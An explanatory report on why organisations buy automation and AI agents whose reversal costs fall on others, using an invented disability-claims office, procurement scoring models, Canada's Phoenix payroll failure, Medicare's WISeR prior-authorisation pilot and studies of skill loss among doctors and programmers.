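# Why Cheap, Fast Automation Is Bought When Others Pay to Undo It

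## What it means to buy automation that is costly to undo

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines or software. Offices and factories have bought it for generations, and lately they have begun to buy AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks of many steps by acting through other software. For example, one agent can draft a letter, send it and make the payment. Many of these purchases are easy to reverse, but others are hard because the people who knew how to do the work have left by the time the buyer wants people to do it again. The savings from a purchase that is hard to reverse come early and go to the buyer, while the cost of undoing it comes late, if at all, and much of it can fall on staff, customers, citizens or taxpayers.

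### One purchase, followed through

In this invented example, a regional office employs 60 reviewers, who decide 40,000 disability support claims a year. Claimants wait eleven weeks for an answer and go without money in the meantime. Everyone stands to gain from a faster process, and nobody has taken a risk yet.

A manager then writes the business case, which compares the expected savings with the price. The reviewers cost £50,000 each a year, or £3 million in total. An automated system could decide the routine claims for £500,000 a year, and ten reviewers would stay on for the difficult ones, at another £500,000. That would save £2 million a year. After £1 million for set-up and redundancy pay, the office would be £9 million better off over five years. The managers gain straight away because they can put the figure into the next budget. The business case leaves out the cost of going back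 to reviewers. Claimants would bear part of that cost, but they have not seen the business case.

The office next puts the work out to tender, and companies bid for it. The office is now the operator, the organisation that buys an automated system and uses it to run a function. The winning company is the vendor, which sells or hosts the system. According to *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026), public buyers usually check the price, the vendor's stability and its performance under the contract, but not where the system's training data came from, how well it withstands deliberate manipulation or whether anyone can explain its outputs. The paper reviews earlier literature and does not count actual tenders, so it shows a gap in standard procedure but not how many offices fill that gap themselves. Where nobody fills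 it, the vendor makes a sale, and the office and its claimants bear a risk that no one has examined.

The signed contract sets up a delegation, in which people hand a task or decision to an automated system. The delegation is shallow in the first months, when the system only recommends and a reviewer signs each decision. The reviewers agree with it nearly every time, and after half a year the office deepens the delegation by letting the system decide routine claims alone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat this as a change in kind. A system with permission to act directly can do more, faster and with effects that are harder to reverse, and the operator gives up a chance to review the decision first. The vendor now has a steady income and the office has its first savings. The claimants get quicker answers, but they are also the first to bear the serious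 risk of a wrong refusal. They may struggle to contest one because, as Salahuddin and colleagues point out, public bodies did not design their appeals processes for algorithmic reasoning.

Then fifty reviewers leave. This step produces nearly all of the saving and most of the later difficulty, because the reviewers were also the office's fallback: the staff, skills, records and procedures with which a function could run without the automated system. The reviewers bear their loss at once. The office's managers have little occasion to notice that it has lost its fallback, because the daily running of the system doesn't require one.

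By the third year the office depends on the system. Other departments use its decisions, the claim files are on the vendor's servers in the vendor's format, and the vendor can raise its price with some confidence that the office will stay (economists call this lock-in). Suppose the office discovers that the system has wrongly refused people with one illness from the start, and wants to take the work back.

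### Being able to stop, and being able to do without

The contract almost certainly lets the office switch the system off, but that same day it would have ten reviewers and enough claims for 60. Sienicki and Sienicki write that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access it needs to intervene, and still find intervention hard because it has no workable alternative. They want people to ask whether a delegation "remains reversible in practice", whatever rights exist on paper.

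The paper lists six things on which the capacity to intervene depends. Four concern stopping the system, namely whether anyone can locate the harmful process, observe what it is doing, find a person with effective authority over it, and isolate it from the rest. The other two concern what happens afterwards, which depends on how far important functions rely on the system and whether an independent fallback exists. The fallback needs to be independent because a second automated system built on the same model would probably share the fault that made the office want to stop using the first. The list is a conceptual aid without weights or measurements, and it was written for a discussion of human extinction and permanent loss of control, which are very different from disability claims. But the mechanism of dependence is similar enough for the list to apply here.

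Reversal cost is the total cost, to everyone affected, of returning a function to people or moving it to another system, including the harm done in the meantime. Suppose the office needs nine months and £4 million to recruit and train fifty reviewers, recover the files and keep paying the vendor in the interim. During those months, 12,000 claimants wait far longer than they should, and the resulting debts, missed rent and missed treatment cost them £2,000 each, or £24 million in total. The reversal cost is £28 million, of which the office pays a seventh. The claimants' £24 million is an external cost, meaning a cost that falls on people who neither made the decision nor agreed to bear its costs.

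Irreversibility is a matter of degree, and the higher the reversal cost, the less reversible the delegation. The office can get its reviewers back, but doing so will be slow and expensive, and other people will bear most of the expense. Sienicki and Sienicki set a strict standard for calling a loss irreversible in the absolute sense, and it is a good one to keep. A loss is not permanent just because it has not been recovered by a given date, and anyone who calls it permanent must explain why every realistic route back has closed. Stopping the system also does not undo earlier damage, since the people it wrongly refused in the first year have already gone without.

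*Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports a conference talk given in October 2026 by Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture. Rojas said that keeping a human in the loop (having a person check or approve what an AI system does) had become "untenable" in government because the department no longer had the staff or contract support. In the invented office, automation removes the reviewers, whereas at the department budget cuts came first and became the argument for automation. Rojas did set conditions, including minimal privileges for the AI agents and continuous monitoring of the networks they run on. These conditions help an agency catch a misbehaving agent, but they don't provide anyone to do the agent's work.

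### Three kinds of purchase that can go wrong

Plenty of automation disappoints, but most of those failures are outside the scope of this report. For example, a firm might buy scheduling software that never works properly, keep its rota clerk throughout, and write off three years of fees. That is a bad purchase, but the firm bears the cost itself, so it has good reason to choose better next time.

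Suppose a shop's chatbot gives customers wrong information about refunds for a week. The purchase harms other people, but it is easy to undo. The shop can stop the harm in a minute by turning the chatbot off, and the staff who used to answer these questions are still there to take over. The customers may have a claim for what they lost.

The disability office differs from both, since undoing its purchase is costly and others pay much of that cost. A little algebra shows why the combination matters. Let *S* be the saving if the system runs its full term, *s* the saving up to the moment of withdrawal, *p* the chance that the operator has to withdraw it, *R* the reversal cost and *a* the share of *R* that the operator pays. The purchase looks worthwhile to the operator when

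$$(1-p)S + p(s - aR) > 0$$

and it is worthwhile for everyone counted together when

$$(1-p)S + p(s - R) > 0.$$

The two tests differ only in *a*. If the operator pays the whole reversal cost, as the firm with the scheduling software does, the tests are identical. If *R* is close to zero, as with the chatbot, they nearly agree, though the formula leaves out the harm done before anyone shut it down. They differ most when *R* is large and *a* is small.

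With the office's figures, *S* is £9 million, and *s* is £3 million if it withdraws the system after two years. The operator's test then comes to 9 − 10*p*, so the purchase looks good to the office unless the chance of withdrawal exceeds 90%. The test for everyone comes to 9 − 34*p*, which turns negative at about 26%. Anywhere between those two numbers, a sensible manager who reads the budget correctly will buy a system that leaves people as a whole worse off. No one has to be careless or greedy for this to happen. Below 26% the purchase is a good one even with the claimants' losses in the sum, and plenty of real purchases presumably sit there. (The sum ignores what the dismissed reviewers lose, which would lower the threshold, and what claimants gain from faster answers, which would raise it.)

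A purchase that is easy to undo can also become hard to undo. In the first months, while all 60 reviewers still worked there, the office could have gone back to the old way within a day, much like the shop with its chatbot. That changed as reviewers left, although nobody had signed anything to change it.

### How much organisations have handed over

On 3 December 2026 the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) released its first survey on trust in AI agents. EY and Oxford Economics questioned 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. The results, as reported in EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), suggest that some organisations already delegate a lot to agents. Forty-one per cent of the leaders said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Agents could start financial transactions at 21% of organisations,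 and sign and execute contracts at 19%.

Sixty-five per cent of the same leaders said they could halt an agent or revoke its access at once, but this does not show how many of their organisations could carry on with the work afterwards. Only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery in place for most or all of their agents. Nearly all respondents (99%) reported at least one problem or near miss in the past year that needed intervention, but EY did not ask how serious these were, so little can be concluded from that number.

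Large organisations account for most of the recent growth. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), an annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than a billion dollars in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year before. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

Official statistics cover all AI, not only agents. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the bureau's business survey that about 41% of US firms with 250 or more employees were using AI in some business function by early October, up from about 30% in February. For firms with fewer than five employees, the figure was 23%. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Congress's auditors, says the Defense Department had reported 378 AI uses as of February. Those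 the auditors examined included agents and automatic target recognition. The count is a crude measure because one use might be a search tool and another a system that picks out targets.

### The case for moving quickly

Automation often does what its buyers hope. Claimants wait eleven weeks under the old arrangement, and they will keep waiting that long while the office delays the change out of caution. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and two of them may decide the same claim differently. An office can at least test software on thousands of past claims before relying on it.

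Automation saves time in ordinary use. Will reports that an official at the US State Department estimated its chatbot saves each person about two hours a week, which is a twentieth of a 40-hour week across a very large staff. At the same conference, Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health said AI had let his institute discover in days, rather than months, that an idea fails. Finding this out early saves most of the money. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, and half said it helped them make better decisions.

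An operator that rents AI has no machinery to write off and can move to a better tool next year, but it can easily cancel a monthly contract only while someone else can do the work. Natalie Buda Smith, director of digital strategy at the Library of Congress, told the conference that AI is "more like a utility than a capital investment". Her comparison supports the argument that the worry about reversal is out of date where equipment is concerned, but people also find it very hard to do without a utility.

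Gains are harder to find for whole organisations. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 37% of respondents credit AI with any effect on operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. For the next three years, the executives expected productivity to rise by 1.4% and employment to fall by 0.7%. AI tools were much weaker in the earlier period than they are now, so the results for those years are rather limited evidence about today's agents.

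The invented office, which lets 50 of its 60 reviewers go, is an extreme case in 2026. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports a Census Bureau survey, conducted between November 2025 and February 2026, in which 2.0% of firms said AI had reduced their total employment over the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased it, and 95.7% saw no change. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but about half that share now report that it did. Most firms that use AI probably still employ people who could take the work back, at least for as long as those people stay in practice.

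## Why price and promised savings decide the purchase

The business case for the disability office had no entry for the cost of going back to human reviewers, and a manager who wanted to add one would have struggled to find a place for it. Buyers usually use one standard calculation to choose between bids and another to justify the spending, and neither normally has a line for the cost of reversing the automation.

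### How a buyer scores bids

In the simpler scoring method, the buyer lists its minimum requirements, marks each bid as a pass or a fail, and takes the cheapest bid that passes. US federal agencies call this "lowest price technically acceptable". It works well for printer paper, where quality above the minimum is worth little. In the other common method, the buyer gives each bid points for price and quality, using weights published in advance. Often the cheapest bid gets full points for price and the others get proportionally fewer, so a bid at twice the lowest price gets half.

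Suppose the office receives two bids for a five-year contract. Vendor A asks £500,000 a year. Vendor B asks £650,000, and the extra money covers two measures that would help the office return to manual review. B will hand over the claim files every month in a format the office can open without B's software, and it will pay thirty former reviewers to decide claims by hand two days a month so that they stay in practice. The office marks quality on accuracy, speed and security, and weights price at 60%.

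| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Price over five years | £2.5m | £3.25m |
| Price points (out of 60) | 60.0 | 46.2 |
| Quality points (out of 40) | 32.0 | 33.6 |
| Total | 92.0 | 79.8 |

Bid A wins easily, and it would also win under the simpler method if both bids passed. Giving quality more weight hardly helps B, which would win only if the weight on price fell below 15%. None of the quality questions covers what B does better.

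The comparison so far omits the cost of reversal. Undoing A's system still costs £28 million, of which the office pays £4 million and claimants bear £24 million. With B's files and practised reviewers, the office could take the work back in three months instead of nine, which would cost it £1.5 million and claimants £8 million. If there is a one-in-five chance that the office will have to withdraw whichever system it buys, the expected reversal cost is £5.6 million for A and £1.9 million for B. Adding these to the prices gives £8.1 million for A and £5.15 million for B, and B wins by 93.6 points to 70.1.

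But if the office adds only its own share of the reversal cost, A still wins, 92.0 to 89.4. The new line changes the result only if it also covers the claimants' losses.

B would probably never make this offer. Vendors read the scoring rules before they bid, and one that wants the contract will drop the thirty reviewers and cut its price. Proportional scoring also favors very low opening prices, such as the $1 AI subscriptions that vendors offered US agencies in 2025, because a price that low pushes every rival's score for price towards zero. Life-cycle costing, which adds the costs of running and disposing of a purchase to its price, could include the cost of reversal, but someone would still have to estimate it.

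### Payback, present value and savings spent in advance

Managers use a business case to decide whether to buy at all. The quickest test is the payback period, the time it takes for savings to cover the initial outlay. The office spends £1 million at the start and saves £2 million a year, so its payback period is six months. The calculation leaves out everything after that date, so a reversal cost in year three would not change the result even if the manager wrote it down.

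Net present value is a better test because it covers the whole life of the purchase. It reduces each later sum by a discount rate *d*, since a pound next year is worth less than a pound today:

$$\text{NPV} = -C_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{B_t}{(1+d)^t}$$

Here *C*₀ is the initial outlay and *B*ₜ is the net saving in year *t*. At a discount rate of 3.5%, the office's purchase has a net present value of about £8.0 million. Discounting makes late costs look smaller. A reversal cost of £28 million in year five counts as £23.6 million today at 3.5%, and as £17.4 million at 10%, a rate that a company might use. Anyone approving the purchase would still notice either figure, so the reversal cost is overlooked only because nobody enters it in the calculation.

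Leaving the reversal cost out of the total has the same effect as entering zero, which is a worse guess than most. Managers still have a respectable reason for leaving it out. They can read the saving off the payroll, but to estimate the reversal cost they have to guess how likely the automation is to be withdrawn and what waiting does to claimants, and finance departments are right to distrust guesses.

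After approval, the finance department may take the £2 million out of the office's next budget, because savings left in a budget tend to get spent on something else. The money for the reviewers then runs out on the date in the plan, whether or not the system works. Australia's government likewise counted on savings from Robodebt, its automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, before the scheme had produced them.

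### Why a competent manager or vendor neglects the fallback

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, worked out how an employer should pay someone who has two tasks when the employer can measure only one. The employee receives a salary plus a bonus *α* for each unit of measured output. Effort on one task makes effort on the other more burdensome, so a bonus for the first draws effort away from the second. In simplified notation, the best bonus is

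$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - kB_2}{1 + r\sigma^2 m}$$

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and *k* is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. The denominator allows for risk and grows with the employee's dislike of risk (*r*), the noise in the measure (*σ*²) and the rate at which the effort becomes more burdensome (*m*).

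In the office, the measured task is saving money and the unmeasured one is maintaining the fallback. Suppose an extra hour spent on savings is worth £100, an hour spent on the fallback is worth £250, and each hour on savings takes 0.4 hours away from the fallback. The £100 gained then equals the £100 lost, so *B*₁ − *kB*₂ is zero and the office should pay its manager no bonus for savings. Holmström and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why employers often pay flat salaries even where they could measure some of the output well.

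The formula assumes a bonus strictly proportional to the measure, a standard kind of random noise, and a single period of work. Its result also depends heavily on whether the two tasks compete. If writing down the rules for the vendor also updates the office's own manuals, *k* is negative, and rewarding savings helps the fallback. Many public managers are rewarded for savings with a promotion or an easier budget round instead of a bonus, and the model fits those rewards only by analogy.

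The vendor has its own reasons to neglect what the contract leaves out. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) started from the fact that no contract can specify everything. A contractor who spends *e* on finding economies saves *c*(*e*) but damages quality by *b*(*e*). For everyone counted together, the best level of spending is where

$$c'(e) - b'(e) = 1,$$

meaning that the last pound spent brings back a pound after subtracting the damage. The contractor keeps the saving and doesn't bear the damage, so it carries on until *c*′(*e*) = 1, which is too far. For example, the office's vendor might save £100,000 a year by ignoring the doctors' letters that claimants attach, and cost claimants £300,000 in wrong refusals. If the contract requires only a decision within ten days, the vendor has complied with it.

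In the model, public employees can't make such a cut without permission and gain little from it. They also gain little from improving the service, so the contractor has the stronger incentive to improve quality. Hart and colleagues therefore favoured public provision only where cuts do serious damage that contracts or competition cannot prevent, and where innovation matters less. They applied the model to prisons.

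The model leaves out reputation, which may restrain a vendor that hopes to win the next contract. It also compares public with private control, but the office could lose its reviewers even if it built its own system. And because software can be tested on old claims, a contract may be able to specify accuracy better for software than for people. That probably helps with wrong refusals more than with the fallback, which accuracy tests don't cover.

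### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2009 Canada's federal government set out to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the government budgeted C$310 million, half of it for new software named Phoenix, and expected to save about C$70 million a year starting in 2016–17.

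Most of the saving was to come from cutting the positions of pay advisors, the specialists who process pay and correct errors. The plan eliminated about 1,200 of these positions and created 550 jobs at a new pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, 460 of them for advisors. Advisors had been handling an average of 184 employees' files each. The department in charge expected each to handle 200 once they worked in one place, and 400 once Phoenix was running.

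In the spring of 2012, IBM, the contractor, estimated that building and introducing the software would cost C$274 million, but the approved budget was C$155 million. The department did not consider asking for more money, and the three executives running the project cut the work to fit the budget. They removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, and decided not to test some others. They did not revisit the promised savings of C$70 million, although they had shrunk the system that was supposed to produce them. Auditors later checked 111 of the 984 functions due at launch. Thirty were missing, and a fifth of the rest had failed testing and were not retested. In June 2015 the executives also cancelled a trial in one department, because the software had major defects and a later trial would have delayed the launch.

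Staffing was a separate problem. Many experienced advisors did not move to Miramichi, and the centre filled up with people new to the job. By July 2015 the department knew that each advisor could handle only about 150 files, fewer than before the move. The centre could handle 69,000 of the 92,000 files it already held, and another 92,000 were coming. At 150 files each, handling all 184,000 would have taken more than 1,200 advisors, about as many as the plan had eliminated.

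By January 2016, keeping the old system would have been difficult. Officials arguing for the launch of Phoenix told department heads that a delay risked leaving too little money and too few advisors to keep the old system running. They had reason to stress this, but the shortage of advisors was real. Two weeks later, the consultancy Gartner recommended starting with a few departments and running both systems side by side, which would have required the staff the plan had cut. Phoenix went live in 34 departments that February and in the other 67 in April. The contingency plan was less than two weeks old at the first launch, and in all but one of its scenarios Phoenix stayed in operation during repairs.

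In April 2016, 30% of employees had an error in their pay. A year later 51% did, and by June 2017 the government had more than C$520 million in outstanding over- and underpayments.

Cutting and moving the staff early caused the first backlog. Requests were already piling up in Miramichi while its advisors still used the old software, so Phoenix did not cause that backlog. The early cuts also left too few experienced people to correct mistakes and made it much harder to go back. Bad software caused other problems. The Auditor General of Canada traced increases in both pay errors and outstanding requests to the functions that the executives had removed or postponed. The 55 departments that kept their own advisors, about 800 advisors in all, lacked those functions too, so experienced staff could not have prevented every error. The two causes then made each other worse, because the missing functions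 created manual work for a centre that was already behind. The audit does not estimate how much of the damage each one caused.

The auditors blamed an "incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". The department's top official heard about the project only from the executives running it, who left out the serious problems. Better oversight might well have stopped the launch, but it would not have restored the advisors. Holmström and Milgrom would predict the executives' attention to budget and deadline, but a single case, famous because it failed, is weak support for their theory.

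The government is still paying for Phoenix ten years later. In March 2026 the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* gave a preliminary estimate of more than C$4.2 billion for a replacement called Dayforce, equal to 60 years of the savings Phoenix was meant to bring. Not all of that is the cost of undoing Phoenix, since Dayforce will handle human resources as well as pay and the government would have needed a new system eventually. But the estimate is again incomplete, because it leaves out important costs that departments will bear in making the move. Officials had not yet decided how to measure the savings from Dayforce.

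In September 2025 the pay centre had a backlog of 233,653 transactions, two-thirds of them more than a year old. The auditors were fairly content with how officials were managing the replacement, but they warned about a January 2026 decision to shorten the schedule by about three years. Officials had made that decision partly to avoid the cost of running two pay systems at once.

### Paying a vendor for each refusal

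A buyer that distrusts forecasts can pay the vendor a share of the savings instead. The US government is trying this in Medicare, its health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR has required doctors in six states to get approval before treatment (prior authorisation) for more than a dozen procedures. Doctors who skip this face a review before Medicare pays them. Private technology companies do the reviews, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) encourages them to use AI. Waste is a real problem, and CMS cites an estimate that it makes up about a quarter of US health spending.

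Under the rules in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a company earns the following for each refused request that qualifies:

$$\text{payment} = \text{benchmark} \times (1 - h) \times 25\% \times q$$

The benchmark is roughly what Medicare has recently paid, on average, when patients in that state received the service. The discount *h* is the share of claims for the service that Medicare was already refusing as medically unnecessary in 2025, and *q* is a quality multiplier between 90% and 100%. With a benchmark of $1,000, a discount of 10% and a top quality score, a refusal earns $225 and an approval earns nothing.

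With the lowest quality score, a company earns $202.50 for the same refusal. It could make up the difference by refusing 11% more requests. The digital-rights group EFF, which sued to obtain records about the pilot, also pointed out how little a low score costs a company.

The saving in this formula is partly assumed. When a doctor never provides the service, nobody knows what Medicare would have paid, so CMS uses the average. It does not subtract the cost of any treatment the patient has instead. CMS may also advance half of a company's projected payment before the deadline for doctors to resubmit refused requests, and correct the amount later.

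CMS foresaw that companies might refuse too many requests. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several safeguards, including a review by a licensed clinician before any refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense. The company earns at most one payment per patient and service, and it loses that payment if an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold pay or expel a company. Doctors who have had at least 90% of their requests approved can become exempt.

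These rules make a wrong refusal unprofitable if somebody contests it successfully. If the patient gives up, the company keeps its money whether or not the patient needed the treatment. The task being measured is refusing claims, and the patient's health counts mainly through appeals and a quality score with little money attached.

The pilot has reduced treatment. Researchers at Minnesota and Brown universities compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country over the two years before the launch and the six months after it. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to other states, and the other targeted services by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, which is good evidence that prior authorisation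 caused the drop. The effect on injections shrank from 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that the raw count of injections fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere.

The study could not establish whether patients needed the treatment they missed, and nobody can say whether the pilot is worth having without knowing that. The financial gain may also be small at first. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, the health-policy research group KFF expected a modest effect in the first year. Most of the spending on the targeted services goes on skin substitutes for wounds, and that spending has grown largely because their price has risen.

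The evidence of delay is clearer. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies during the first three months. One had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. In April, 16 hospitals in Washington State reported that procedures they once completed in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved, and that they had hired staff for the paperwork. Senator Cantwell's office, which opposes the pilot, describes a retired postman, housebound by back pain, who waited more than seven weeks for approval of an injection. The formula does not include his wait or the hospitals' extra staff.

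In early December 2026 WISeR was still running. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress. A House committee voted in June to cut off the pilot's funding, but that bill stalled, and in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. The current funding law expires on 11 December, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Ending the pilot would be fairly easy because the contractors that normally process Medicare claims are still in place, a fallback Canada lacked with its Phoenix payroll system.

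### Managers who automate too slowly

Managers fear public failure as well as missed savings. When a new system breaks down on its first day, newspapers look for someone to blame, while nobody gets much credit for a system that works. A cautious official may therefore put off a good purchase for years, and the business case will not show the harm from that delay either. If automation cut the disability office's wait from eleven weeks to two, each year of delay would mean 360,000 extra weeks of waiting for claimants. Even at £20 a week, that is £7.2 million, more than three times the office's annual saving.

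Both theories allow for this objection. In Hart and colleagues' theory, public employees have little to gain from improving a service. In Holmström and Milgrom's, employees neglect whatever isn't measured, whether that is a queue or a fallback. Some public bodies surely do automate too slowly for these reasons.

But this fear does little to prevent reversal costs. It is strongest when a failure comes soon and is easy to blame on someone, whereas the cost of going back may arrive after the people responsible have changed jobs. Three people headed the department in charge of Phoenix during its seven years of development. The project's executives chose to keep the launch date and risk a disaster rather than face the immediate embarrassment of missing it.

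The disability office could reassure a nervous manager by keeping all its reviewers until the system had worked for a year. That would cost £2.5 million in salaries and eliminate the first year's saving, which was much of the reason to buy the system.

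## How the staff and skills needed to take work back are lost

Keeping all 60 reviewers for a year would protect the disability office only if they continued to decide claims. Reviewers who only watch a system decide claims get little practice. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft, where engineers had automated normal operation and left people to take over when something went wrong.

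Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, pointed out that manual skill fades without use. An operator who once ran a plant well by hand may, after years of monitoring an automated one, be no better than a beginner when they have to take over. Knowledge fades too, because people quickly recall only what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by changing something and seeing the result. Operators need more skill in an emergency than on a normal day, because something is already wrong with the plant. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

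The automated plants of 1983 also relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand. Later generations would not have that experience. The paper offers reasoning but few measurements, and much of it concerns people who have minutes or seconds to act, whereas a disability reviewer can look up a rule and decide tomorrow. But an office can also lose the people who learned the work by doing it.

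### From sixty reviewers to none

Once the invented office lets its system decide routine claims alone, its 60 reviewers see only the claims it passes to them. Hard cases keep some of their skills sharp, but the reviewers get slower at ordinary claims and gradually forget what one looks like. Going back, which at first took a day, would now take perhaps a few weeks of practice. Long experience may protect the reviewers less than they expect. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a test of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted the quality of a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did.

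Reversal becomes slow when fifty reviewers leave. The office needs nine months to replace them, and more money would shorten that only a little, because the ten who stayed have to teach fifty newcomers while deciding claims themselves. Training that starts after a failure does nothing for the claims that arrive before it ends. Gan and Gan treat skill as a stock that drains during the wait. If an office must always have *K* competent reviewers, loses a share *δ* of them each period, and waits *L* periods before recruits are useful, it has to start with

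$$K_0 = \frac{K}{(1-\delta)^{L-1}}$$

Suppose the office loses 10% of its reviewers each quarter and waits three quarters for recruits. To have at least 60 reviewers throughout the wait, it would have to start with about 74, but it has ten.

The office also stops hiring juniors. New reviewers used to spend a year or two on simple claims before taking difficult ones, but the system now decides those simple claims. The ten remaining reviewers have no successors, and they are the only people who can teach the job. A good manual might partly replace them, but the benefit rules change every year. The vendor updates its software to match, while nobody updates the manual because nobody works from it.

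Reversal becomes impracticable around the time the last of the ten retires. Even then, the office could hire reviewers from a neighbouring region if that region still employs some. By Sienicki and Sienicki's strict standard, one office acting alone will therefore seldom suffer an irreversible loss, but an occupation could if every office automates it in the same decade. A single office's business case would not include this risk, because each office can assume that the others are still training people.

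Employment statistics might not give much warning either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a "stock–formation gap", in which data on AI adoption show far more about how employers use the skills people already have than about whether newcomers are acquiring any. The paper does not claim that AI has already damaged learning on a large scale. Some employers are hiring more beginners. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that IBM is tripling its graduate recruitment, although an AI agent answers 94% of the queries its human resources department receives.

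### Doctors working without their AI

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) followed 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that began using AI to highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after it arrived.

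In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Skill loss is only one possible explanation, because other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics filled the free places from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Hurried doctors may miss more, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient, which matters more for cancer, did not change. On days with the AI switched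 on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found before without it. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI made up for, or different patients and busier clinics explain part of the fall.

Newer research is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, that share fell from 28.3% before AI to 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment.

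Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains why the Norwegian results differ from the Polish ones. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and any harm may wear off once the AI is gone. But the Norwegian trial could also have missed a loss of skill. Its less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which might hide some decline, and a few of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. The AI had not improved the experienced doctors' results, so perhaps they never relied on it.

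In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) put AI in half the examination rooms of a single centre and compared 4,712 matched procedures over three years. Adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, cautioned that the study team included developers of the AI system.

A lasting loss of skill among practising doctors now looks less likely than it did when the Polish study came out. However, these doctors all kept examining patients themselves, with or without a marker on the screen. The office's fifty reviewers stop doing the work altogether, so the colonoscopy results probably understate how much skill people in their position lose.

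### Beginners who learn with AI

Evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment at the AI company Anthropic with 52 programmers, most of them experienced. All had to write two short programs using a code library they had never seen. A random half had an AI assistant that could produce the complete answer. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

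The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people working without AI made more errors and had to fix them.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four participants had it write everything. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so better learners may have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the task, and nobody tested what participants remembered a month later. The assistant was an older chat model, GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because they require even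 less of the user.

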